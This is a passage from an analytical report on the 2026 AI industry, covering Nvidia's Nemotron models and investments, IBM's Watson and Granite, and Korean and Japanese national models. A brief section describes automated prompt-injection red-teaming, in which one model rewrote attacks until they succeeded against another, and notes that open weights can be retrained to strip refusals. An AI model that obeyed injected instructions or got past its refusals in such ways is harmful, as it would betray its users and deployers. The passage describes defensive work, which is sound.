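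24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA Nemotron for Science* (2026) calls a free chemistry dataset from Nvidia a "loss leader" for its hardware. Briski (2026), in *NVIDIA Open Models Advance Europe’s Sovereign Intelligence Across Industries*, promotes Nvidia's open models to European organizations that want control, because they can customize the models with local data and run them on their own infrastructure. A government that does this buys its own chips, when it might otherwise have shared a cloud provider's.

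In November 2026 Nvidia also announced an agreement to buy the model-hosting company Hugging Face, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The purchase fits the same plan, because Nvidia gains from almost any open model that people run on its chips, including Chinese ones.

### Very fast, and behind the leaders

Nvidia reports that Ultra generates text 5.9 times as fast as the Chinese model GLM-5.1, 4.8 times as fast as Kimi K2.6 and 1.6 times as fast as Qwen 3.5, measured as total output from the same kind of chip. The test used short inputs and very long outputs, which suits the Mamba design. Nvidia also ran Ultra on its own serving software and the other models on a different program, so the model's design may not explain the whole gap.

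Nvidia described Ultra's accuracy as "on-par" with those competitors, but outside assessments were less favorable. Digital Applied's *NVIDIA Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives Ultra's score on the Artificial Analysis index as 48, six points behind Kimi K2.6 but ahead of other American open-weight models. (Amazon's Ergo later scored 38, but on a newer and harder version of the index.) DeepLearning.AI's *Nvidia’s Nemotron Goes Big* similarly found that Ultra was far faster than its competitors but not in the top tier for performance.

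Nemotron 3.5 Super is more impressive for its size. Nvidia distilled it from Ultra on a trillion tokens, and it solved 51.8% of SWE-Bench Pro, more than Ultra did. Microsoft reported 52.8% for MAI-Thinking-1, which has almost three times as many active parameters. A single chip running Super can produce up to 4,856 tokens per second while giving each user at least 50. But on DeepSWE, Super solved only 24.6% of tasks, or 34.5% when it made several attempts in parallel and checked them, while Amazon measured 74.2% for Ergo.

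Nvidia has a reason to be content with this position. A free model as good as GPT-6 Astra or Opus 5.5 would take business from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies use many Nvidia chips, and Nvidia owns shares in both.

### Promised investments and money paid

Nvidia invests in other companies that train models. In September 2025 it signed a letter of intent to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages, as OpenAI installed at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. That plan never became a binding contract, and Nvidia instead committed $30 billion in OpenAI's February 2026 funding round. It also agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, and has bought smaller stakes in Mistral, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

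Nvidia's cash-flow statement is a better guide to what it has paid. The company spent $58.1 billion on other companies' stock in the nine months to October 25, 2026, nearly 12 times as much as a year earlier, according to *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies’ stock in 9 months* (Osmonbekov, 2026). That figure covers data center financiers and other private companies as well as labs. Even if Nvidia paid OpenAI and Anthropic the full $40 billion in those months, at least $18 billion went to other companies.

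Critics call this circular financing, meaning that Nvidia gives customers the money they use to buy its chips. Suppose it invests $10 billion in a lab. The lab pays all of it to a cloud company for computing, and the cloud company spends $6 billion of that on Nvidia chips. At Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%, those chips cost $1.5 billion to make, so Nvidia gets back $4.5 billion in gross profit:

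$10 billion − $4.5 billion = $5.5 billion.

Nvidia seems to have bought a $10 billion stake for $5.5 billion, and it also reports $6 billion in sales. Whether this is a bargain depends on whether another customer would have bought the chips at the same price. If so, the investment brought in no extra sales and Nvidia's true cost was the full $10 billion. If not, Nvidia funded the demand for its own chips, and its sales make the market look healthier than it is.

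For now the first case is closer to the truth, because chips are scarce. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, told analysts in November that suppliers were "working feverishly to build more." Wheatley (2026) reported in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* that Kress had just become interim chief executive after Jensen Huang, the co-founder behind the investment strategy, resigned.

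Nvidia answered the charge in a memo to analysts in November 2025. It argued that its investments were small compared with its revenue, and that the companies it backed earned most of their money from outside customers. The first argument is much weaker now. Nvidia's stock purchases rose from about 3% of its revenue in the first nine months of its previous financial year to roughly a fifth this year. Nvidia reported revenue of $96.2 billion and $115.8 billion in the last two quarters, so most of its sales still can't be its own money coming back, but the share that could be is no longer trivial.

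The second argument is stronger, since millions of people and companies pay for ChatGPT and Claude. But OpenAI has lost money for years, and investors, including Nvidia, pay part of its computing bill. Sales to the largest cloud companies made up 56% of Nvidia's data center revenue last quarter. Those companies are rich enough to buy chips without outside financing, though they buy many of them to serve OpenAI and Anthropic. Sales to smaller AI clouds and other customers, who are more likely to need financing, almost tripled in a year.

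Besides buying stock, Nvidia has guaranteed $118 billion of other companies' obligations, including $105 billion for one data center project in Ohio, and has another $32 billion in commitments to smaller cloud companies, Osmonbekov reports. It pays on a guarantee only if the other company can't, but in a slump many of them would likely be unable to pay at the same time. Those payments would add to two other losses. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that Nvidia was "double exposed" because it would lose chip sales while its investments fell in value.

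Nvidia's revenue is real, and the charge that it manufactures demand is mostly wrong while chips are short. But its investments make its sales a less reliable sign of independent demand, and they would make a downturn worse. Kress said that Nvidia looks closely at a customer's strength and plans before it helps finance a data center, which is sensible but gives little protection if the whole industry is too optimistic.

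### Nvidia's frontier risk policy

Nvidia published its *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* in early 2025. The policy rates each model from 1 to 5 based on its capabilities, intended use and autonomy. Models with higher ratings need a more detailed assessment and more senior approval, and those with the highest rating also need the agreement of an independent committee inside the company, such as its AI ethics committee. The policy covers the risks of cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; manipulation; and large-scale unlawful discrimination.

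Nvidia describes the levels broadly and did not tie them to results on particular tests, so an outsider can't easily check whether it rated a model correctly. If Nvidia discovers serious misuse, it can return to an earlier version or withdraw the model, but those safeguards work better for a hosted model than for Nemotron, whose weights are open.

Nvidia trained Ultra to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a document that an agent reads. One Nemotron model rewrote attacks until they worked on another, and Nvidia trained Ultra on the successful ones. This protects companies that use the model as released, but it doesn't stop someone who wants help with a weapon from retraining the weights to remove refusals. Model Risk Bench, which Nvidia announced in December 2026 with contributions from Microsoft, is a separate framework that helps businesses assess the models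 they use.

### Watson, from *Jeopardy!* to cancer treatment

IBM was famous for AI long before it released a large language model. In February 2011, its Watson system beat Ken Jennings and Brad Rutter, two of the best players in the history of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Watson generated many possible answers to each clue, searched a stored library for evidence about each one, and combined hundreds of scores into a confidence level. It pressed the buzzer only when that level was high enough.

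IBM then took the Watson name into medicine, where the problem was much harder. Each quiz clue has a known answer, and IBM had thousands of old clues to practice on. Good cancer doctors disagree about treatment, and it can take years to learn whether a choice was right.

The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent $62 million on an IBM Watson adviser and shelved it in 2016 without using it to treat patients. University of Texas auditors criticized how the center bought and paid for the project, but did not judge whether the technology worked.

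Doctors at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York trained IBM's main product, Watson for Oncology, to recommend treatments. In 2017 the health news site STAT reported that IBM had sold it to dozens of hospitals without publishing a study of its effect on patients. The next year STAT obtained internal IBM presentations that described "unsafe and incorrect" recommendations. In one invented test case, the system suggested a drug that can cause serious bleeding for a man who was already bleeding severely. No one showed that the system had harmed a real patient. The training cases, which numbered from 106 for ovarian cancer to 635 for lung cancer, were also mostly invented, so the system had largely learned the preferences of a few doctors at one hospital.

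Published studies mostly measured how often Watson agreed with local doctors. At a hospital in Bangalore, Somashekhar and colleagues (2018) found 93% agreement on breast cancer. Zhou and colleagues (2019) found 96% agreement on ovarian cancer in China but only 12% on stomach cancer, which Chinese doctors treat differently. These studies did not show that patients lived longer. Agreement is also a weak test, because a system that always agrees with doctors adds little, and disagreement doesn't show who is right.

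In January 2022 IBM agreed to sell the data and analytics parts of Watson Health to the investment firm Francisco Partners. Press reports put the price at more than $1 billion. IBM had spent roughly $4 billion on acquisitions for the business. The buyer renamed it Merative.

### Granite and the legal protection around it

IBM had promised that Watson would transform cancer care. It made a much narrower promise for its Granite language models, which it introduced in 2023. IBM (2025) described its aim as "small, efficient, practical enterprise AI," meaning models that summarize documents, search company records or call other software.

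Granite 4.0, released in October 2025, combined Mamba and attention. Its largest model at launch had 32 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. Soule and Bergmann of IBM report that the design can cut memory use by more than 70% when a model handles long inputs for several users at once. That lets a business use cheaper chips, including AMD's, so IBM's free models do not necessarily help Nvidia.

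IBM Research's *Granite 4.2 brings native reasoning to enterprise agents* describes IBM's latest language models, which have 3, 8 and 30 billion parameters. They are dense, meaning every parameter is active for every token, and they run on a wider range of software. IBM built them on the Granite 4.0 foundation models and added a trillion tokens of synthetic code. It used reinforcement learning to train all three in mathematics, science and tool use, then trained the two larger ones in software engineering and command-line work.

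IBM documents its data better than most developers, and Stanford researchers ranked it first for transparency in 2025. For Granite 4.0, it named several of the public collections used in its 22-trillion-token corpus. IBM calls the data "ethically acquired" based on its own review, but one of the collections, DataComp-LM, consists of text from public web pages, and most of the people who wrote those pages never gave permission.

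The Granite models come under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell them, with no revenue limit like the one Amazon set for Ergo. The licence does not protect users from lawsuits, but if a company runs Granite on watsonx.ai, IBM's paid platform, IBM will cover claims that the model's output infringes someone's intellectual property, with no cap on the amount. IBM's *Granite* page adds that customers do not have to indemnify IBM in return. A bank could download the same model free, but it would not get this protection. The protection gives the bank a reason to pay IBM, and a cautious legal department may value it more than a few extra points on a benchmark.

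IBM also promotes its ISO 42001 certificate to customers. An outside auditor issued it for how IBM manages AI development, but it doesn't certify that any particular answer from Granite is correct or safe.

### Granite Guardian and IBM's AI governance

Granite Guardian is a model that screens another model's inputs and outputs. A customer can use it to check a user's request for violence, bias or an attempted jailbreak before the request reaches the main model. After the main model answers, Guardian can check whether the documents given to the main model support the answer. It checks for one risk at a time and outputs "yes" or "no", with the probability of "yes" serving as a score. The customer chooses the score at which to block text. A lower cutoff catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text.

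IBM's researchers reported in 2024 that Guardian scored 0.871 on tests of harmful content and 0.854 on tests of unsupported answers. The first score means that Guardian rates a randomly chosen harmful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 87% of the time. It is therefore useful as a filter but would be a poor choice as the only defense. Guardian also works with other companies' models, so IBM can sell monitoring of AI models to customers who don't use Granite.

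IBM began selling watsonx.governance in late 2023. The software keeps an inventory of a company's AI systems, records who approved each one and for what purpose, and monitors them after launch for falling accuracy or biased results. A bank could use it to show an examiner how a lending model reached production. The value of those records still depends on the bank's own decisions, such as how much bias is too much.

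IBM's own decisions go through its AI Ethics Board, a group of senior people from research, law, policy and the business divisions. Staff in each division, called focal points, review projects first and pass the riskier ones to the board. This gives the board a role in everyday business decisions that an outside advisory panel would lack. IBM publishes little about which projects the board has stopped, so it is hard to tell how often the board blocks profitable ones.

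Facial recognition is the clearest case of IBM giving up a product. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that IBM's software misclassified the sex of darker-skinned women 34.7% of the time, compared with 0.3% for lighter-skinned men. In June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, told Congress that the company no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. He also opposed its use for mass surveillance and racial profiling.

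IBM was a small seller of facial recognition software, so it gave up less than a market leader would have. The term "general-purpose" also left room for exceptions. In 2023 The Verge and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a £54.7 million contract for a British government biometrics system that would include face matching. IBM replied that the system compared photographs with a database, could not process live video and did not break its promise. That is a fair reading of the 2020 letter, though narrower than many people's.

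### Where Granite stands

Granite 4.2 is far from the frontier. The scores below are percentages reported by each model's developer, and the developers may have set up the tests differently.

| Benchmark | Granite 4.2 30B | Nemotron 3.5 Super | MAI-Thinking-1 | Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2025 | 89.2 | — | 97.0 | 99.8 |
| GPQA | 66.4 | — | 84.2 | 91.3 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 57.0 | — | 73.5 | 80.8 |
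| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 29.2 | 62.7 | — | — |

Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's best model, so the real gap is wider. Granite does best on competition mathematics, where small models with reasoning training have caught up quickly. It does worst on command-line tasks, which are closer to what a business would want from a coding agent. Nemotron 3.5 Super more than doubles Granite's score on those tasks with fewer than half as many active parameters, though it needs much more memory.

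IBM isn't trying to close the gap. In *Granite 4 bets big on small models*, IBM said its goals were wide distribution and low running costs. In October 2025 it agreed to build Anthropic's Claude into some of its software, which it would hardly need if Granite could do the hardest work. *IBM's Enterprise AI Bet Is Paying Off* (Kovar, 2026) reported that Krishna told analysts a year later that "deploying more models or building more agents will not be enough," and that companies would gain more from running AI securely and efficiently. IBM sells help with this, and can do so whichever lab has the best model.

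## Korean and Japanese companies building national models

Several large companies in Korea and Japan train their own language models, often with public money. None of these models is at the frontier, and their customers could buy a better foreign one. Language is one reason to build them. In 2021 Naver, Korea's largest search company, reported that Korean made up 0.02% of GPT-3's training data. Tokenizers designed mainly for English also split Korean and Japanese text into more tokens, which makes each answer more expensive.

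Companies also want to keep control of their data. In 2023, Samsung banned ChatGPT and similar tools on company devices after engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT. Governments worry about access too. OpenAI blocked users in China from its API in July 2024. Korea and Japan are American allies, but they still don't want to rely entirely on foreign suppliers. They also hope domestic models will give local engineers experience and local chipmakers customers.

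Some of these aims don't require training a model from scratch. A company can protect its data by running a downloaded foreign model on its own machines, and improve the model's Korean or Japanese with further training. The main reasons to train from scratch are industrial skill and long-term independence.

### Korea's contest

The Korean government launched its national foundation model project in June 2025, aiming for at least 95% of the performance of the world's leading models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). That August it chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Naver Cloud, the startup Upstage and NC AI, which belongs to a game company. The government supplies chips and training data and helps teams recruit researchers. It tests the models about every six months and eliminates teams until two remain.

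LG's model came first in the January 2026 round. The science ministry eliminated NC AI, which had the lowest total score, and Naver Cloud, which had used a Chinese component. Motif Technologies, a small startup, then won a vacant place in an extra selection. Five of the eight judges in that selection had also judged earlier stages, according to 최 (2026), in *[2026 국감] 독파모 추가선정 위원 8명 중 5명, 기존 심사에도 참여*, and members of parliament criticized the overlap.

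### What counts as training from scratch

AI developers routinely borrow one another's published designs. The dispute in Korea was about borrowing trained parameters.

On January 1, 2026, Ko Suk-hyun, who runs the startup Sionic AI, alleged that Upstage had derived its Solar Open model from GLM-4.5-Air, a Chinese model. Ko had compared the models' normalization weights, which are multipliers that keep the numbers inside a model at a manageable size. Their cosine similarity was about 0.99, where 1 means that two lists are proportional. But these weights usually start at 1 and stay positive, so lists from unrelated models also look alike. For two long, independent lists with the same mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected similarity is about

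μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, that is 1 / 1.01 ≈ 0.99. Upstage showed its training records at a public session the next day, and Ko later apologized.

The evidence against Naver was much stronger. The vision encoder in its entry, the part that turns an image into numbers a language model can process, closely matched the one in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, with a cosine similarity of 99.5%. The correlation, which avoids Ko's mistake by subtracting each list's average first, was still 99.0%. Naver acknowledged using Alibaba's encoder but argued that it was a standard, replaceable part and that Naver had trained the core language model itself.

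The ministry decided that teams could use open-source designs but had to reset the weights and retrain them. Without this rule, Naver Cloud's total score would have been high enough to advance. The decision was harsh if the aim was secure access, since Naver already had its own copy of the encoder. It makes more sense as a test of whether a Korean team can build every important part. Critics complained, with some justification, that the ministry should have stated the rule clearly before the teams built their models.

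### The second round

In August 2026 the ministry eliminated Motif, even though Motif had the best benchmark results. 최, 안 and 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, 독파모 세부점수 공개…SKT 1위·업스테이지 순*, give the full scores, which the ministry published after Motif asked for them:

| Team | Benchmarks (40) | Experts (35) | Users (25) | Total (100) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SK Telecom | 22.2 | 29.3 | 19.1 | 70.6 |
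| Upstage | 22.7 | 29.1 | 18.1 | 69.9 |
| LG AI Research | 20.6 | 29.5 | 18.9 | 69.0 |
| Motif | 24.6 | 27.1 | 14.1 | 65.8 |

Without the user scores, Upstage would have had 51.8 points, Motif 51.7, SK Telecom 51.5 and LG 50.1, and LG would have been eliminated instead of Motif. The users were 49 heads of AI startups and 185 members of the public, as 서 (2026) reports in *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위*. They knew which company had made each model. LG and SK Telecom are household names in Korea and Motif is not, so brand recognition could have affected the result, but Motif's model may also have been less pleasant to use.

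The benchmarks also drew a complaint, because AfterQuery, an American data company, had reportedly offered to raise contestants' scores on particular tests. Artificial Analysis, whose index supplied 25 of the 40 benchmark points, found no sign of systematic memorization. But people in the industry told 서 (2026), for *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*, that Artificial Analysis sees only a model's answers, which reveal little about how its developer trained it. No one has shown that Motif accepted such an offer.

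The contest points convert back into index scores at a rate of 25 points to 100 on the index. Motif's 11.9 points match its published score of 47.4. SK Telecom got 13.4 of its benchmark points from a separate Korean test, which leaves 8.8, or about 35 on the index. China's Kimi K2.6 had scored 54 earlier in the summer. If the index hadn't changed in between, SK Telecom's model reached about 65% of Kimi's score and Motif's reached 88%. An index score is a crude measure, but the teams were clearly well short of the 95% target.

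The government is considering hiding the developers' names in the final round, which it had resisted because a model's answers can reveal who made it. 이 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수*, reports that a testing body is renting chips for a blind trial evaluation, and that no contestant or affiliate may operate the machines. The order specifies at least 2,256 GB of chip memory, the amount in 16 Nvidia H200s and just enough to hold a trillion parameters at 2 bytes each.

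### A thousand chips or ten thousand

In December 2026 three teams remained, and the ministry planned to choose two finalists in February. *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* (Lee, 2026) reports that the ministry had raised its support from around 768 Nvidia B200 chips per team to about 1,000. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister in charge, has conceded that this is too few for a frontier model. On 1,000 comparable chips, Microsoft's pre-training run for MAI-Base-2 would have taken 608 days instead of 38.

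The government therefore plans a separate frontier program, with 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of equity investment. Nam (2026) reports in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to data. Companies must match the money. The contest's finalists are not guaranteed a place but may receive some preference.

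Ryu told reporters that competing on equal terms with the richest American companies was unrealistic, and that the target was roughly the level of China's best open models (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진" [일문일답]*). That limit is sensible, since the state's share is less than 2% of Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026, but it weakens the case for the original contest. Lee Seong-yeob, a professor at Korea University, argued in Lee's *[COVER STORY] Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project* (2026) that companies and public bodies would choose the frontier model if it succeeded.

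The South Korean government plans to fund its frontier AI program from a new Future Response Fund, according to 이데일리's *정부, 국산 프론티어급 AI 개발에 4.7조 출자* (2026). On December 2, parliament passed the 2027 budget but cut the fund's planned spending from 45.4 trillion to 39 trillion won, 조 (2026) reports in *2년 연속 시한 지킨 825조원 예산안…여야 '자평' 속 혁신당 '밀실 심사'*, so the program may get less than the government proposed.

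### The Korean companies' models

LG's first contest entry, K-EXAONE, has 236 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active. LG reported that the model solved 49.4% of the software repairs in SWE-Bench Verified, compared with 73.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2. Its successor, K-EXAONE 2.0, had the lowest benchmark total in the second round. LG said it had needed to make the model much larger to compete with frontier models and that the benefits would take time to appear.

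SK Telecom's A.X K2 has 688 billion parameters, up from 519 billion in A.X K1. *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것* (안 and 서, 2026) reports that it improved on the older model by 32.2 percentage points across 14 benchmarks and by 83.9 points on long texts and agent tasks. A gain of 83.9 points is barely possible on a 100-point scale, so both figures are probably relative increases.

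Naver has been building these models the longest. Its 2021 model, HyperCLOVA, had 204 billion parameters, more than GPT-3. Naver did not disclose the size of the main HyperCLOVA X model, which followed in 2023. The version it entered in the contest has 32 billion parameters, and Naver reported that this version earned the top grade in the main subjects of Korea's university entrance exam.

Samsung stayed out of the contest. It announced its Gauss model in November 2023 and Gauss2 a year later. Gauss2 has three versions, the smallest of which can run on a device. Samsung has not published the size of any Gauss model. It uses Gauss mainly to help its own employees write code and documents. Its Galaxy phones also rely on Google's Gemini.

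### Naver's safety framework and the AI Basic Act

Naver published an AI safety framework in June 2024, shortly after it signed the Seoul commitments. The framework covers the risks of people losing control of an AI system and of people misusing one. To guard against loss of control, Naver said it would evaluate its most capable models every three months, or sooner if performance rose sixfold. That trigger is hard to apply, because a model that already scores above 17% on a test can't improve sixfold on it.

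To address misuse, Naver considers what a system is for and how strongly it needs safeguards. It might restrict a specialized biochemistry system to authorized users, and would withhold a risky general-purpose system until it had reduced the danger. These rules are reasonable, but Naver, like Nvidia, did not tie them to measurable capability levels.

Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026. Companies must tell users when a product relies on generative AI and label the product's AI-generated output. For "high-impact" uses such as hiring, lending and medical devices, they must also manage risks, have humans supervise the system and have a way to explain its results.

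The strictest safety duties apply to advanced models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. Their developers have to identify and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report the results to the government. LG trained K-EXAONE on 11 trillion tokens, so the standard estimate is

6 × (2.3 × 10¹⁰) × (1.1 × 10¹³) ≈ 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

or 1.5% of the threshold. Even 1,000 chips running for a year at the speed estimated for Microsoft's would reach only about 16% of it. The planned frontier program, with 10,000 faster chips, could pass it. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $22,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

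### Japan's homegrown and adapted models

In Japan, too, "domestic" covers models with very different origins.

| Company | Model | Starting point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| NTT | tsuzumi (7 billion parameters, 2023); tsuzumi 2 (30 billion, 2025) | From scratch |
| SoftBank | Sarashina2 (up to 70 billion in its dense versions, 2024) | From scratch |
| NEC | cotomi (13 billion at first, 2023) | From scratch |
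| Fujitsu | Takane (2024) | Command R+, from Canada's Cohere |
| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 7B (2024) | Mistral 7B, from France |
| Rakuten | Rakuten AI 3.0 (about 700 billion, 2026) | DeepSeek-V3 architecture |

NTT designed tsuzumi 2 to run on a single chip, so that a hospital or city office can keep it on its own premises. SoftBank has built a larger model, with about 460 billion parameters. Fujitsu helped train a 13-billion-parameter model from scratch on Japan's Fugaku supercomputer, but later adapted a foreign model for its main business product.

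Rakuten promoted Rakuten AI 3.0 as Japan's largest high-performance model and credited the open-source community. Users soon found DeepSeek-V3 listed in the model's configuration file, though Rakuten had not mentioned it in the announcement. The file shows that Rakuten used DeepSeek's design, but it doesn't prove by itself that Rakuten started from DeepSeek's parameters. The episode resembled the Korean dispute, except that no contest rule was involved.

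Japan's main support program, GENIAC, has been more open to projects that build on foreign models. One participant, the startup ABEJA, gave France's Mixtral model further training in Japanese. The economy ministry and NEDO, a public research funding agency, started GENIAC in February 2024. Developers apply in rounds, and the program pays for much of the winners' computing. The first three rounds supported 10, 20 and 24 projects. Spreading the money this widely helps many companies learn, but leaves too little for any of them to build a frontier model.

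Japan's government has since moved toward concentrating its support, as Korea's has. In December 2025 Japanese newspapers reported plans for about ¥1 trillion of support over five years for a new company, involving SoftBank and the startup Preferred Networks, that would build a model with a trillion parameters. The government still counts adapted foreign models as domestic for use in its own offices. The seven models that Japan's Digital Agency chose for a trial in March 2026 included two adapted ones, Takane and a version of Meta's Llama, alongside tsuzumi 2, cotomi and a Sarashina model.

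### Do national models serve local users better?

LG's own report on K-EXAONE is a good test because it compares the model with foreign models that were current in January 2026. All scores are percentages.

| Korean benchmark | K-EXAONE | OpenAI gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-235B | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KMMLU-Pro (professional licensing exams) | 67.3 | 62.4 | 71.6 | 72.1 |
| KoBALT (linguistic knowledge) | 61.8 | 54.3 | 56.1 | 62.7 |
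| CLIcK (language and culture) | 83.9 | 74.6 | 81.3 | 86.3 |

DeepSeek beat K-EXAONE on all three benchmarks, including KMMLU-Pro, which LG's researchers had created. K-EXAONE still did well for its size, since DeepSeek is larger, with 37 billion active parameters. It was also clearly better than Qwen at Korean grammar and meaning. But the comparison left out the best closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and including them would probably have made K-EXAONE look worse.

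Local training does help models handle Korean. In 2025 SK Telecom reported that A.X 4.0 scored 78.3 on the older KMMLU exam, compared with 72.5 for GPT-4o, and needed about a third fewer tokens for the same Korean text. But SK Telecom achieved this by adapting a foreign model, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which weakens the case for training from scratch on language grounds. Rakuten also compared its 2026 model with GPT-4o, which was nearly two years old by then, so the result is weak evidence of how Rakuten's model compares with current alternatives.

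Exams also miss much of what local users need. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University argues in 서's *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* (2026) that a sovereign model has to suit Korean factories and security requirements as well as the language. By that standard, a weaker model that a manufacturer can run on its own premises may be more useful than a stronger one that it can't. Results for local users are mixed so far, and Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, said in August that developers still found the contest models lacking (서, 2026, *배경훈 "독파모 평가 방식 재검토"…3차 평가 '무빙 타깃' 적용*).

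The government will soon have better evidence from ordinary users, who will be able to choose between ChatGPT and a public service offering chatbots and agents based on Korean models. It proposed 250 billion won for the service for 2027, to be run by groups that Kakao, SK Telecom and KT lead. According to 서 (2026), in *[2027 예산안] 과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*, the service could handle about 10 million users a day.

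## Why rich companies struggled to build frontier models themselves

Microsoft, Amazon and Apple had plenty of chips and money, which Korean and Japanese developers were short of, but OpenAI, a much smaller company, still overtook all three. Any explanation also has to account for Google, another huge, established company, which does build frontier models.

### Microsoft's warning in 2019

The best evidence from the time is an email that Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, sent to Nadella and Bill Gates on June 12, 2019. It became public in the US Justice Department's antitrust case against Google (Confino, 2024). Scott admitted in the exchange, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019), that he had been "highly dismissive" of the leading AI labs while they competed at playing games. He changed his mind when they used the same infrastructure for language, and he became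 "very, very worried" after comparing Microsoft's ability to train models with Google's.

Scott's main example was BERT-large, a Google language model with 340 million parameters. Microsoft had the design but needed about six months to train its own version because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had been using BERT for at least six months before that, so it had a year to put the model into products and start on larger ones. He wrote that Microsoft had very smart people in machine learning, but its core deep learning teams were very small, their ambitions had been constrained, and the company was "multiple years behind the competition in terms of ML scale."

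Nadella forwarded the email to Hood the same day to explain "why I want us to do this," meaning the OpenAI investment. Scott was therefore helping to make the case for a deal and had some reason to stress the gap. The public copy also leaves out most of what he wrote. But he wrote the email before anyone knew which companies would fall behind, which makes it more reliable than most later accounts.

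### Profits worth protecting

In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow argued that a monopolist has less reason than a newcomer to invest in the same invention. The newcomer would gain all the profit from it, while the monopolist would gain only the increase over the old profit that the invention replaces. Economists call this the replacement effect.

Suppose a company earns $10 billion a year from a search engine, and an AI assistant would earn $12 billion but end the search business:

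incumbent's gain = $12 billion − $10 billion = $2 billion

entrant's gain = $12 billion − $0 = $12 billion

If developing the assistant costs the equivalent of $5 billion a year, only the entrant will build it. Suppose that after the entrant launches, competition cuts the search engine's profit to $2 billion a year, and the incumbent could earn $8 billion if it had an assistant too. Building one is now worth $6 billion a year to the incumbent, which is more than it costs.

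Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind most current language models, in 2017, and had a capable chatbot called LaMDA in 2021. Google allowed only limited tests of LaMDA until ChatGPT appeared, then rushed out a public chatbot within months.

The replacement effect is a poor explanation for why Microsoft and Amazon struggled. Microsoft had a small share of the search market, so a better way of answering questions threatened Google's profits far more than Microsoft's. Amazon had almost no profit to protect in Alexa, which reportedly lost billions of dollars a year. If the replacement effect were the main cause, Google should have had the weakest models of the three. The effect better explains why Google was slow to release a product than why other companies lacked a good model.

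### Alexa's old design

Rebecca Henderson and Kim Clark's *Architectural Innovation* (1990) distinguishes a product's parts from its architecture, the way the parts fit together. A company that makes one design for years organizes itself around that design. Each team looks after one part and talks to other teams mainly about how their parts connect. This works well until someone connects similar parts in a new way, because managers see familiar parts and underestimate the change. Henderson and Clark studied companies that made the machines for printing circuits onto chips. In nearly every new generation of machines, the established leader invested heavily and still lost its position.

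Former Amazon employees interviewed by Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa’s shot to dominate AI*, said Alexa used a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules to turn a command into an action. Separate divisions, each with hundreds of employees, handled home, music, shopping and other kinds of request. Mihail Eric, a research scientist at Alexa from 2019 to 2021, wrote in *How Alexa Dropped the Ball on Being the Top Conversational System* (2024) that each Alexa "skill" worked like an independent bot, so the system could not carry conversational context from one to the next.

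A single language model has to serve all the divisions. When the home team trained the model further on its own examples and the music team then did the same, the model got worse at home requests. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. One scientist told Goldman that finding a balance for 12 divisions was "almost a lottery." The new Alexa also had to keep doing what the old one did well, such as turning on a light promptly. In November 2024, employees warned in an internal memo obtained by Del Rey (2024) that the new Alexa was too slow.

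Goldman's sources were mostly anonymous and had left the company. Amazon called their information dated and denied that it had made Alexa a low priority. But Eric used his own name and described similar problems in an earlier period, which makes their general account more credible.

Siri and Google Assistant had trouble too, and *How AI Kingpins Lost the Chatbot War*, a summary of New York Times reporting, lists both among the products that lost out to ChatGPT. Google still built Gemini because it had research labs that did not depend on its assistant. Henderson and Clark's argument explains the delays to assistants well, but it doesn't explain why Amazon's Nova models also trailed, since they did not have to fit Alexa's old design.

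### Talent and research culture

Microsoft either had enough skilled engineers or could find them, although Scott's complaint about small teams suggests a shortage. Eight months after his email, the company announced Turing-NLG, which had 50 times as many parameters as BERT-large. A larger model isn't necessarily a better one, but the increase shows how quickly Microsoft could improve.

Senior people's doubts about the approach were a bigger problem. In 2018 Harry Shum, who led Microsoft's AI research, wrote that he had visited OpenAI a year earlier and had seen no "immediate breakthrough in AGI," according to court filings GeekWire reviewed from Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft. At Amazon, a senior data scientist told Goldman that he had gathered evidence about generative AI in mid-2022 but could not convince his directors to change strategy.

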